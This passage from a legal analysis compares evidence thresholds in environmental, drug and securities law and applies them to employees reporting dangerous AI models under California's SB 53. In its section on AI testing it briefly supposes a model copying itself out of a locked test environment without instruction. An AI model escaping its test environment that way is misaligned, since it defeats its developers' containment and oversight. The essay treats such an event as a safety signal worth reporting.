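A California court could also keep the three factors but apply them to the risk instead of the catastrophe. It would then ask how likely the model is to have both the dangerous ability and safeguards that leave it open to misuse, how soon people will have access to it, and how bad the result could be. The Senate committee must have thought in roughly this way about its reactor engineer, who could be nearly certain of the defect and still think a meltdown unlikely.

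## How does environmental law act on uncertain evidence of harm?

Applying the three federal factors to the risk instead of the catastrophe has some precedent in environmental law. American environmental statutes often let officials act when something "endangers" the public, and since the 1970s judges have had to decide what that means when nobody can identify a victim. Their answers depend heavily on what the official wants to do. Evidence strong enough to require a company to report a chemical may be too weak to justify limiting it, and closing a factory may require stronger evidence still.

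### Fibres in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company's plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, crushed low-grade iron ore, kept the iron and flushed the rest, about 67,000 tons a day, into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972 over ordinary water pollution, but in June 1973 the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained fibres much like amosite, a form of asbestos. Duluth and several smaller towns got their drinking water from the lake, and the plant's dust blew over Silver Bay. After 139 days of trial and more than 100 witnesses, the trial judge ordered the discharges to stop at once, which meant closing a plant with over 3,000 employees.

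The company appealed. Judge Bright of the Eighth Circuit, in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), considered the discharges into the air and the water separately because the evidence about them differed.

The evidence of harm from air was stronger. Asbestos workers died of lung cancer at five to eight times the expected rate, and some people who had only lived near an asbestos mine or with an asbestos worker developed mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer. But the experts could not say how many fibres Silver Bay's air contained, only that it contained more than the air in St. Paul. The lack of sick residents proved little, since asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had opened in 1955.

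For the drinking water, there was no direct evidence that swallowing asbestos is harmful. But asbestos workers had died of gastrointestinal cancer at two to three times the expected rate, and one theory was that they had coughed up and swallowed fibres. The trial court commissioned a study of tissue from recently deceased Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and the researchers found virtually no fibres from the plant. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had said beforehand that such a result would persuade him that the water had been safe so far. After the study, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. Bright agreed that the study did not prove the water safe, but he gave it some weight, mainly as evidence that there was no emergency.

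Arnold Brown, a doctor the court had appointed as an impartial expert, said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone in Silver Bay would get cancer. But as a physician, he could not consider "with equanimity" the presence of a known human carcinogen in the air and water when nobody knew a safe level.

Bright's ruling follows Brown closely. He wrote that harm could not be called "more likely than not" and that the evidence established at most a "reasonable medical concern". The water pollution statute allowed courts to stop discharges "endangering" health, which he read as covering potential harm. The company therefore had to stop, but it could have a reasonable time to move its waste onto land, which it expected to cost $243 million. It had to address its air pollution sooner than its water pollution. Bright thought the trial judge had abused his discretion by ordering immediate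 closure, which would have required an imminent danger.

Bright also criticised the trial judge's finding that the discharges "substantially" endangered people, because the word did not specify the probability of harm or its consequences. SB 53 uses the word "substantial", so a court applying the statute will have to assess both for itself.

### Leaded petrol

Bright borrowed much of his reasoning from a dissent by Judge Skelly Wright. In January 1975, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, had struck down limits on lead in petrol, and Wright had disagreed. Three days after Bright's opinion appeared, the full court agreed to rehear the case. It upheld the limits by five votes to four, and Wright cited Bright's opinion in support.

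Refiners had been adding lead to petrol since 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and about 90% of American petrol contained it when the D.C. Circuit decided *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large doses, that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, or that people absorb some of it, but the parties disagreed about whether people absorbed enough to cause harm. Most people get more lead from food than from air, and some children get it from flaking paint, so a doctor could not trace a child's illness to exhaust fumes. Researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, and poisoning volunteers would have been unethical.

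The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive. It calculated how much lead city air should add to an average person's blood. Surveys within individual cities found more lead in the blood of people who breathed more of it. Two small clinical studies that accounted for diet gave results close to the calculations. The EPA also hypothesized that toddlers were eating dust contaminated by exhaust. It concluded that lead emissions presented "a significant risk of harm" to city dwellers, especially children, and told refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

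The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and its allies argued that EPA therefore had to prove actual harm. Ethyl's fallback argument was that harm had to be at least probable. Judge Wright rejected both readings, reasoning that a hurricane endangers a town even if the town escapes damage. He added that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one.

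He went further and wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm. Taken literally, this means that an agency may act when

p × H ≥ k

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, and k is the smallest expected harm worth acting on. If k is one expected death, for example, a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths is just enough. Wright never gave a value for k, and he probably didn't intend anything so exact. He thought it would be "bizarre" to rank cancer against lead poisoning.

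Still, his approach treats even an improbable disaster as a danger if it is bad enough, which is hard to reconcile with Prost's sentence about "improbable conditions" in *Chambers*. A researcher's lawyer could ask a California court to adopt his reading of "danger" for SB 53, especially as the statute sets a minimum size of harm and so concerns only very large harms.

The company's lawyer could fairly reply that Wright was describing the powers of an expert agency. He allowed EPA to draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", from trends, from theoretical projections and from preliminary data. One of his reasons for this latitude was that an expert administrator had made the decision, and an individual employee has no such status. But Wright was also deciding whether EPA could regulate an entire industry, a power that an employee does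 not exercise by writing to the Attorney General.

Two other parts of the opinion apply more easily to employees. Wright did not expect a single decisive study, because several inconclusive studies that point the same way can support a conclusion that none of them would support alone. He also said he might well have upheld a decision not to restrict lead, because the court had to decide only whether a rational official could reach EPA's conclusion on this evidence. The disinterested-observer test applies nearly the same standard to an employee. EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and Judge Glickman later denied protection to the policeman McLaughlin for relying on something similar.

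The Clean Air Act also had a stricter threshold for more drastic action. Before EPA could list a pollutant for national air standards, it had to find that the pollutant had an "adverse effect" on health, which Wright took to mean actual harm. Listing required a long series of measures in every state, so he thought it made sense for Congress to demand more evidence first.

Congress endorsed Wright's approach in 1977 by rewriting the Act's main tests to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. EPA used this wording in 2009 when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limits on emissions from new cars, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012. EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that the Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions for their effect on the global climate.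 Its July 2025 draft had also disputed the scientific case. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit the same month it was issued. Because the repeal rests mostly on the limits of EPA's power, a court could rule on it without deciding how much evidence of danger the Act requires.

### Benzene and the size of a risk

Wright did not say how small a risk can be before it stops mattering. Judges came closest to giving a number in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case.

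Benzene, an industrial chemical and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's general policy for substances that cause cancer was to presume that no level was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore never asked for comments on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

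The evidence that benzene was dangerous at 10 parts per million was, in Justice Stevens's words, "sketchy at best". A study of two factories in Ohio had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia, but the report to OSHA wrongly suggested that the workers had generally breathed no more than 15 parts per million. The new limit would require businesses to invest about $266 million and would reduce the exposure of about 35,000 people.

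Stevens held that OSHA first had to find a *significant* risk at the existing limit and could not rely on the lack of proof that the limit was safe. He put the burden on the agency to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. He wrote this part for a plurality, but Justice Powell also thought OSHA had failed to meet its burden, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

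Stevens explained "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between. It didn't need anything near scientific certainty, he added, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

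Under *Benzene*, an agency must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, but it need not show that harm is more likely than not. An agency that is 51% sure that a one-in-a-thousand risk exists has met this requirement, even though the average worker will almost certainly be fine. SB 53's danger test also involves both the probability that a risk exists and the probability of harm if it does. If a researcher is 60% confident in a test result that would mean a 2% chance of a mass-casualty attack, then a significant risk more likely than not exists, provided that 2% is significant.

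A court couldn't use Stevens's one in a thousand as a cut-off for the researcher's 2%, because the two figures describe different kinds of risk. Stevens's figure is the chance that a particular worker dies after years of exposure. If 35,000 workers each had that chance, about 35 of them would die. The researcher's 2% is the chance of a single event that may kill many people or never happen. A court could still treat Stevens's figure as a sign that reasonable people worry about risks well below 2%.

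*Benzene* requires stronger evidence of harm than *Reserve Mining* did. Judge Bright acted against a known carcinogen at an unknown dose, and OSHA lost with roughly the same kind of evidence. The statutes differed, but so did the reasoning. Bright weighed what the experts could say about the fibres before choosing a remedy, whereas OSHA followed a rule under which evidence about harm at 10 parts per million made no difference. An AI safety employee who argued that any model not proved safe is dangerous would be repeating OSHA's mistake.

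### Precaution and the risks of acting

The European Union's treaties base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which permits action before the evidence is complete. The EU courts also apply the principle to public health, and they set out its limits in 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*.

Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that this would breed resistant bacteria in the animals, and that the resistance would pass to bacteria in people and stop a related group of human medicines from working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health, but the Council, which represents the member states, withdrew the drug's authorisation in December 1998.

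The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. But they may act before scientists have fully demonstrated that a risk is real or how large it is, as long as the data available at the time adequately support it. They also may not insist on zero risk, since no product could meet that standard. The Council could depart from its advisory committee's conclusion because it had scientific reasons of its own, including evidence in the committee's report. An employee who disagrees with the company's official assessment might likewise use the assessment's own data to explain the disagreement.

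The main objection to the precautionary principle is that it ignores the risks of taking precautions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that almost every precaution creates some danger. A regulator who delays a new drug may prevent side effects, but patients may die waiting for it. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

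This is a strong objection to banning an activity until somebody proves it safe, which is roughly what some proposals to put the burden of proof on AI developers would do. It is much weaker against the decisions described above, because the people who made them also considered the harm that regulating might cause. Before EPA could prohibit a fuel additive outright, it had to find that the likely replacement would be less dangerous. In *Reserve Mining*, the steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage its members' health more surely than the lake water would. Bright found this fairly persuasive, and it was one of his reasons for giving the company time.

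### Testing before there is proof

Sometimes an agency wants a test done only to find out more about a possible harm. Requiring strong evidence of harm before the test would be self-defeating, because that evidence would come from the test.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets EPA order manufacturers to test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk of injury". In the 1980s, EPA ordered tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, an industrial chemical, and the manufacturers sued, arguing that EPA first had to find that an unreasonable risk more likely than not existed. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), holding that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting such a risk.

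The court applied this standard separately to toxicity and exposure. EPA needed a more-than-theoretical basis for thinking that the chemical was toxic enough, and that people came into contact with enough of it, to create an unreasonable risk. It could infer contact from how factories made and used the chemical, without identifying a specific worker who had been exposed. EPA had to answer industry evidence against that inference only if the evidence reduced the probability of exposure to a merely theoretical level. Even a single brief contact could be enough if the chemical might be harmful at that dose.

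The ruling sets a low standard, but EPA still had to base its finding on results or circumstances that made the suspicion that a chemical is poisonous more than imaginary. In 2016 Congress allowed EPA to order tests for certain purposes without making this finding.

### The duty to report a substantial risk

The closest environmental counterpart to SB 53 is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. It requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to tell EPA immediately when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The duty has been in force since January 1977. In April 2026, EPA announced in *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2026) that it was seeking approval to keep collecting these reports.

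Under EPA's 2003 policy statement, the duty also falls on any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information. A company can take over its employees' duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, but it must then tell each employee who reports, in writing, whether it passed the report on to EPA. If it did not, it must remind them of their protected right to go to EPA themselves. Independent laboratories and contractors have no such duty, so the client has to report what they find.

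Somebody must also have obtained the information. A company doesn't have to search for evidence of harm, but the law treats it as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position would know, so deliberate or careless ignorance is no excuse. The policemen's case in Washington imposed much the same duty on employees.

The hardest step is deciding whether the information is serious enough. EPA's guidance page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of the seriousness of the effect and "the fact or probability of its occurrence". EPA does not consider the chemical's usefulness or the cost of restricting it. That makes sense for a report, since EPA can weigh the benefits later if it decides to act. A researcher who reports a dangerous AI model should likewise not have to show that the danger outweighs the model's potential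 benefits.

Seriousness and exposure trade off, much as probability and severity did for Wright. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, EPA presumes that people are exposed simply because the chemical is on the market. For lesser effects, the company should consider how much exposure there is. EPA offers a rough scale for poisons that animals swallow:

- If half the animals die at a dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report without considering exposure.
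- If it takes between 50 and 500 milligrams, the decision depends on how much people are exposed.
- If it takes more than 500 milligrams, the company need not report.

A company should report preliminary results too. If tumours have already appeared in animals killed partway through a long study, it should not wait for the study to end, even if the tumours are benign. It also shouldn't withhold a result because it doubts that the finding applies to humans. It doesn't need to do its own risk assessment. Computer modelling of how a chemical might spread is not reportable by itself, but it can help interpret real measurements.

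For an AI model, toxicity corresponds to what the model can do, and exposure to who can use it and with what safeguards. By analogy with EPA's guidance, a sound test showing that a publicly available model gives expert help with a biological weapon would be worth reporting before anyone had estimated the probability of an attack. The researcher's model is still a few weeks from release, so exposure is likely but hasn't happened yet. An employee with a forecast and no test result would have weaker evidence, like a company with only a computer model.

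A company does not need to report information that only confirms what EPA has on file. Otherwise, it has 30 calendar days to report, although the statute requires it to do so "immediately". EPA previously allowed 15 working days, and companies complained that this was too short. Companies must still report chemical spills and other emergencies by telephone at once.

Reporting also takes little work. The policy statement estimates that an initial report takes an average of 27 hours, whereas Reserve Mining expected to spend $243 million on changing its operations. A false alarm is much easier to tolerate when it leads only to a report, so it is reasonable to require less evidence for reporting.

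Section 8(e) imposes a duty to report, while SB 53's whistleblower rules give employees a right to. This difference helps the employee's case, because if a company can face a penalty for not reporting a preliminary result, it would be odd to call a scientist unreasonable for voluntarily reporting an equally good one. The analogy is imperfect because EPA's guidance is not binding even on chemical companies, and a "substantial risk" of injury to health can be far smaller than the catastrophes in SB 53.

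### What DuPont did not report

Companies have often read section 8(e) more narrowly than EPA does. In 1991, EPA invited them to search their old files and hand over anything they should have reported, in exchange for capped penalties. By 1996, the agency had reached settlements with 123 companies, according to EPA's supporting statement for the 2026 renewal.

The best-known dispute came later and involved DuPont, which used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told it about a study that seemed to show eye defects in the fetuses of rats that had swallowed PFOA. DuPont tested the blood of female workers at the plant and found evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. It also found the chemical in local drinking water. It did not report the blood result to the EPA, which learned of it about twenty years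 later from a lawyer who was suing the company.

EPA brought a complaint in 2004. The blood result was evidence of exposure but did not show that PFOA had harmed the baby, so a company could argue that the result did not reasonably support a conclusion of substantial risk. But EPA considers exposure to a chemical together with the chemical's known effects. Under its current guidance, new blood measurements are reportable if the chemical is already known to have serious toxic effects and the measurements reveal a level of exposure that EPA did not know about.

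DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute. DuPont did not admit liability and maintained that it had interpreted the reporting rules differently. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the blood result was enough to trigger the duty to report.

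## What evidence of harm triggers a duty in drug law?

Unlike DuPont, which reported too little, companies that test new medicines tend to report too much. In the mid-2010s they were sending the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, tens of thousands of urgent safety reports a year. FDA staff checked a sample and found most of the reports useless. A company loses very little by raising a false alarm, but someone at FDA has to read it. FDA has therefore had to specify what evidence of harm it wants, and the standard changes as a drug moves from its first trial to the pharmacy.

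The maker of an imaginary arthritis pill wants to give it to 1,000 people over 65 and compare them with another 1,000 who get a placebo. The trial is blind, meaning neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which.

### Suspicion during a trial

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the doctors to tell the company immediately about any serious adverse event, such as a death or a hospital stay, even if they are sure the pill didn't cause it. The doctors also give their opinion on whether the pill might have caused the event.

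According to eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current text of section 312.32, the company must notify FDA and every doctor in the trial of one of these events only if it is serious and unexpected and there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. An event is unexpected if the company's safety brochure for the trial does not list it. A "reasonable possibility" requires "evidence to suggest a causal relationship", and the rule gives three examples.

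A single case is sometimes enough to require a report. If a patient on the arthritis pill suffers a serious liver injury, the company must report it, because such injuries are uncommon and drugs are a well-known cause. FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) advises companies to find out first which treatment the patient was getting. If it was the placebo, the pill cannot have caused the injury, and the company has nothing to report.

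A torn tendon is also uncommon, but most drugs don't cause it. One case may be enough to trigger the duty if other evidence suggests the drug caused it, such as the tendon tearing soon after the first dose. Otherwise, the company will often need more than one case.

Heart attacks are common among people over 65, so the company could learn very little from a few individual cases and has to compare the two groups. Suppose 12 people on the pill have heart attacks, against 4 on the placebo. If the pill had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about 8% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. But the rule has no such cut-off, and requires only an analysis indicating that the events are more frequent among people taking the drug. The Supreme Court also declined to require statistical significance in a securities case, *Matrixx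 v. Siracusano*.

The company must send its report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. If the unexpected reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the company has 7 days from when it first received the information, so taking longer to deliberate doesn't extend the deadline. Bernaus and Bournissen (2026), in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, found the same two deadlines for trials in Canada, the European Union, Japan and China. The company doesn't have to admit that the drug caused the harm, and may deny it in the report, which makes it easier to report a suspicion before the cause is established.

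The duty can also arise before the drug has hurt anyone. The company must report animal or laboratory findings that "suggest a significant risk in humans", such as signs that the drug causes cancer or birth defects. According to the rule, such a finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the trial, for example to the consent form.

This part of the rule is the closest match in drug law to a dangerous-capability evaluation, which also measures a hazard in an artificial setting. By analogy, one could test the AI researcher's result by asking whether a careful developer would change its plans because of it, perhaps by adding a filter or delaying the release. If so, it is hard to argue that the result was too weak to report.

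### Why FDA wanted fewer reports

FDA considered a much lower threshold in 2003, when it proposed to define a reasonable possibility as a relationship that "cannot be ruled out". Nearly everyone who commented on the definition opposed it, according to FDA's final rule, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010). Critics pointed out that nobody can completely rule out a drug's role, so companies would have to report almost every serious, unexpected event. FDA and the companies would waste time on false leads and might miss real ones. Companies would also have to keep breaking the blind to see what each patient had taken, which would damage the trials.

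Three comments supported the definition as a cautious approach. The FDA agreed with the critics and required positive evidence of a causal link. It called uninterpretable reports "noise" and complained that companies were urgently reporting events that the patient's disease could easily explain.

The new rule didn't work very well. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes FDA officials' review of a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015. Only 38 of the reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those concerned events that doctors would anticipate in such patients. That left 22 useful reports, or 14%. FDA's cancer office alone had received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year between 2006 and 2014, and the number had risen slightly since the rule.

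FDA's Robert Temple blamed the excess safety reports partly on "anxiety over not reporting something" in *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), an interview published by WCG, a clinical-trials company. The officials who studied the sample also mentioned fear of liability, differences between countries' rules and confusion about when to report an imbalance between groups. One of them, Jonathan Jarow, said companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

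FDA issued its newest guidance for companies in December 2025, replacing a 2012 version. According to the Federal Register notice, the new guidance changes the recommended ways of comparing groups so that companies have less need to break the blind, and it adds advice for small trials and rare diseases. The definition of a reasonable possibility is the same as in 2010.

An employee who told California's Attorney General only that nobody had ruled out a catastrophe would fail FDA's test. Part of FDA's reasoning is weaker for AI, because the safety staff of a handful of developers are unlikely to send the Attorney General thousands of letters a year. But the critics' main point applies fully, since nobody can rule out that a capable model will contribute to a disaster. A standard that every model meets would not help the Attorney General decide which letters to act on.

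One weakness of FDA's rule is that the company makes the final judgment about causation. If a doctor in the trial thinks the pill caused a stroke and the company finds no evidence that it did, the company should not send an urgent report. The company sees data from every hospital in the trial, while the doctor sees only a few patients, but the company also has money at stake. European regulators prefer to receive reports of suspected reactions whether the company or the doctor suspects them, according to DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*. SB 53 deals with the conflict of interest more directly by letting an employee who disagrees with the company report to the state.

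### Halting a trial

The FDA can stop a trial, or refuse to let it start, by imposing a clinical hold. One ground for a hold, under section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), is that the trial exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". This standard is higher than the one for a safety report, because a reasonable possibility that a drug injured one patient's liver doesn't make the risk to everyone else significant. Whether a risk is unreasonable must also depend on the possible benefit to patients, since people dying of cancer may reasonably accept a danger that would be unreasonable in a treatment for sore knees.

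The company has a similar duty. If it determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned within five working days and notify FDA.

FDA can also impose a hold because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples, including animal studies that don't cover the planned dose and impurities that the company has not described well enough. FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. In the *Benzene* case, by contrast, OSHA lost because it had treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to regulate. But benzene was already in use across industries, and OSHA wanted to impose a lasting and expensive limit, whereas FDA is deciding whether a company may give an untested substance to people. A hold may also be short, because the company can correct the problem and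 FDA then has 30 days to review its response.

When FDA puts a running trial on hold, the company may not recruit new patients, and those already taking the drug normally have to stop. FDA usually tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.

SB 53 gives California no comparable power over an AI release. A state official who finds the researcher's letter convincing cannot halt the model's release while the developer runs better tests. As with reports to EPA, the letter therefore needs less evidence than a halt would.

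### Approval and the burden of proof

If the trials go well, the company asks FDA for permission to sell the pill. The law requires "substantial evidence" that it works, defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile applies the same standard to each use listed on the label of a conventional drug. FDA has traditionally wanted two such studies, but since 1997 the statute has let it accept one study with confirmatory evidence.

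The word "could" makes the definition sound like the disinterested-observer test for whistleblowers, but the definition limits the evidence that the experts may rely on. Section 314.126 of FDA's regulations requires a valid comparison with a control group and precautions against bias, such as random assignment. FDA does not consider isolated case reports. A company may therefore have to report a single patient's liver injury to FDA within 15 days, even though FDA would not accept a single patient's recovery as evidence when the company applies for approval.

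FDA must refuse to approve a drug if the company's tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is too little information to tell. The company therefore has to show that the drug is safe. In practice no drug is free of risk, and FDA weighs the harm against the benefit.

Congress strengthened this burden after the thalidomide disaster. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug unless FDA objected within a fixed period. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, held up the application because she found the safety data inadequate, and she kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had no proof of those defects when she first held up the application. In 1962 Congress required companies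 to obtain FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that it works.

The company is also best placed to produce the evidence, since it has the drug, the money and the trial data. If the FDA had to prove harm before it could keep a drug off the market, a company would gain by testing as little as possible. But putting the burden of proof on the company makes patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be good, and Sunstein accused precautionary rules of ignoring this kind of harm.

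Drug law requires substantial evidence from a company that wants to sell its product, but none of this sets a standard for people who warn of danger. If a developer's lawyer argued that the researcher should have had a controlled trial before writing to the Attorney General, the lawyer would be holding an employee to drug law's standard for sellers.

### Warnings after approval

A drug's risks are still uncertain after it is approved. A reaction that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not appear among 1,000 trial patients, but it would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug. The company must therefore update the label as evidence comes in.

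The main standard is in section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). A drug company must add a warning to its label about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, and the causal relationship "need not have been definitely established". Other parts of the label have different standards. The list of adverse reactions should include events for which there is "some basis to believe" that the drug is a cause. For contraindications, the situations in which nobody should take the drug, the company must list known hazards and leave out theoretical ones.

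These differences make sense because the statements have different effects. An entry in a long list of side effects changes few prescriptions, but a contraindication can deprive a patient of a treatment that would have helped. Too many weak warnings would also make it harder for doctors to notice the important ones. FDA's 2021 draft gives this reason for keeping unlikely reactions out of the safety brochure that doctors use during a trial.

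Even a large randomised trial can leave causation in dispute. In 2000, researchers reported a trial in which people taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as people taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the second group. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not confirm or rule out this explanation. In April 2002, the FDA approved a label describing the heart findings. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against placebo found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the Vioxx group. Patients had reason to want the warning well before that trial finished, which is why the labelling rule doesn't require certainty.

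### How a safety signal is computed

After approving a drug, FDA relies heavily on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to a central database. Bernaus and Bournissen trace national systems of this kind to the thalidomide disaster. Companies must report serious and unexpected events within 15 days. If such an event occurs in ordinary use rather than in a study, the company must report it even if it hasn't found a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. FDA accepts weaker evidence here because the company has no control group for comparison.

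Reviewers look for combinations of drug and event that appear more often than they would expect. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It divides the share of a drug's reports that mention an event by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. Suppose the database holds these reports:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis pill | 30 | 1,000 |
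| Other drugs | 100 | 10,000 |

The calculation is then:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Liver failure makes up three times as large a share of the pill's reports as of the other drugs' reports. Under a widely used rule of thumb that Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed in 2001, a drug and a reaction count as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio of these shares is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 30, so liver failure counts as a signal for the pill.

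The ratio only compares reports with other reports, and nobody has counted the people who took the pill and stayed well. It therefore doesn't mean that the pill triples anyone's risk of liver failure. If the pill also caused a harmless rash that 2,000 users reported, liver failure would account for 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though the same 30 people had liver failure.

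The ratio can also rise for reasons unrelated to the drug. Doctors report more cases after a news story, and some patients may already have had liver problems when they started the pill. *An Updated 16-Year Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Safety Profiles*, a study of three antibiotics, describes under-reporting and incomplete reports as limits of the database, especially for less serious events. A signal is a reason to read the individual cases and look for better data, such as insurance records that include patients who had no problem.

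### What AI testing lacks

Some AI tests have a control group. In an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance on a harmful task, testers can give the model to a random half of the volunteers and let the rest use only the internet. Other tests only ask the model exam questions. A high score is hard to interpret, like a heart attack in a 75-year-old taking a drug, because it doesn't show what would have happened anyway. A control group also matters legally because SB 53 has an exclusion for public information. Without one, the company could argue that the researcher's volunteers would have done nearly as well with a search engine.

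A few AI findings are more like the liver injury. If a model copies itself out of a locked test environment without being told to, one clear log may be enough for a report, because ordinary software very rarely does this.

The choice of comparison can mislead, as it did with Vioxx. A developer that compares a new model with its previous one may find little added risk because the previous one was already dangerous. Comparing people who use the new model with people who have no AI model could show a large effect.

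AI developers have a much harder time counting exposure. The maker of the arthritis pill knows that 1,000 trial patients took it, so it can calculate the rate of harm. An AI developer may know how many people use its model, but to estimate the rate of successful misuse it would need to know how many are trying to build a weapon, and those people hide what they are doing. The victims may never have used the model. A year without an attack is therefore hard to interpret, even aside from the statistical problem of drawing conclusions from zero events.

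FDA learns about a drug's dangers partly from patients the drug has already harmed. That is not an acceptable way to learn about events that kill more than 50 people at once, so evidence about AI will have to come mostly from tests that resemble animal studies. Toxicologists can check past animal results against what later happened to patients, and they know that some findings in rats don't carry over to humans. Nobody has a comparable record linking scores on AI evaluations to real attacks, which is a good reason to be cautious about predicting a catastrophe from a test score. But FDA requires companies to report worrying animal results without waiting to see whether people react the same way.

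FDA can also demand any additional information it considers necessary about a safety report, and the company must supply it within 15 days. Because FDA sees many companies' drugs, it can notice a pattern that no single company could. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar right to demand raw test results, so an employee's letter may be the only way for those results to reach the state. It would be unreasonable to expect the letter to contain comparisons that only an agency with every developer's data could make.

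## How does securities law treat uncertain bad news?

American securities law forbids companies to mislead the people who buy and sell their shares. A drug company that suspects its product is hurting people may therefore have to tell its investors as well as the FDA. Bad news is often uncertain when a company first hears it, so judges have had to decide how firm the news must be before leaving it out misleads investors. The answer depends largely on whether the news is "material". SB 53 uses that word without defining it, so lawyers will probably look to the securities cases for its meaning.

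### Probability and size

The usual definition of a material fact comes from a dispute over the sale of TSC Industries. National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to buy the rest. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's influence over TSC. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

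Justice Marshall thought a test of whether a fact *might* matter was too easy to satisfy. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), he required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor *would* see the missing fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. If companies had to disclose anything that might matter, they would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The FDA later had the same problem with safety reports.

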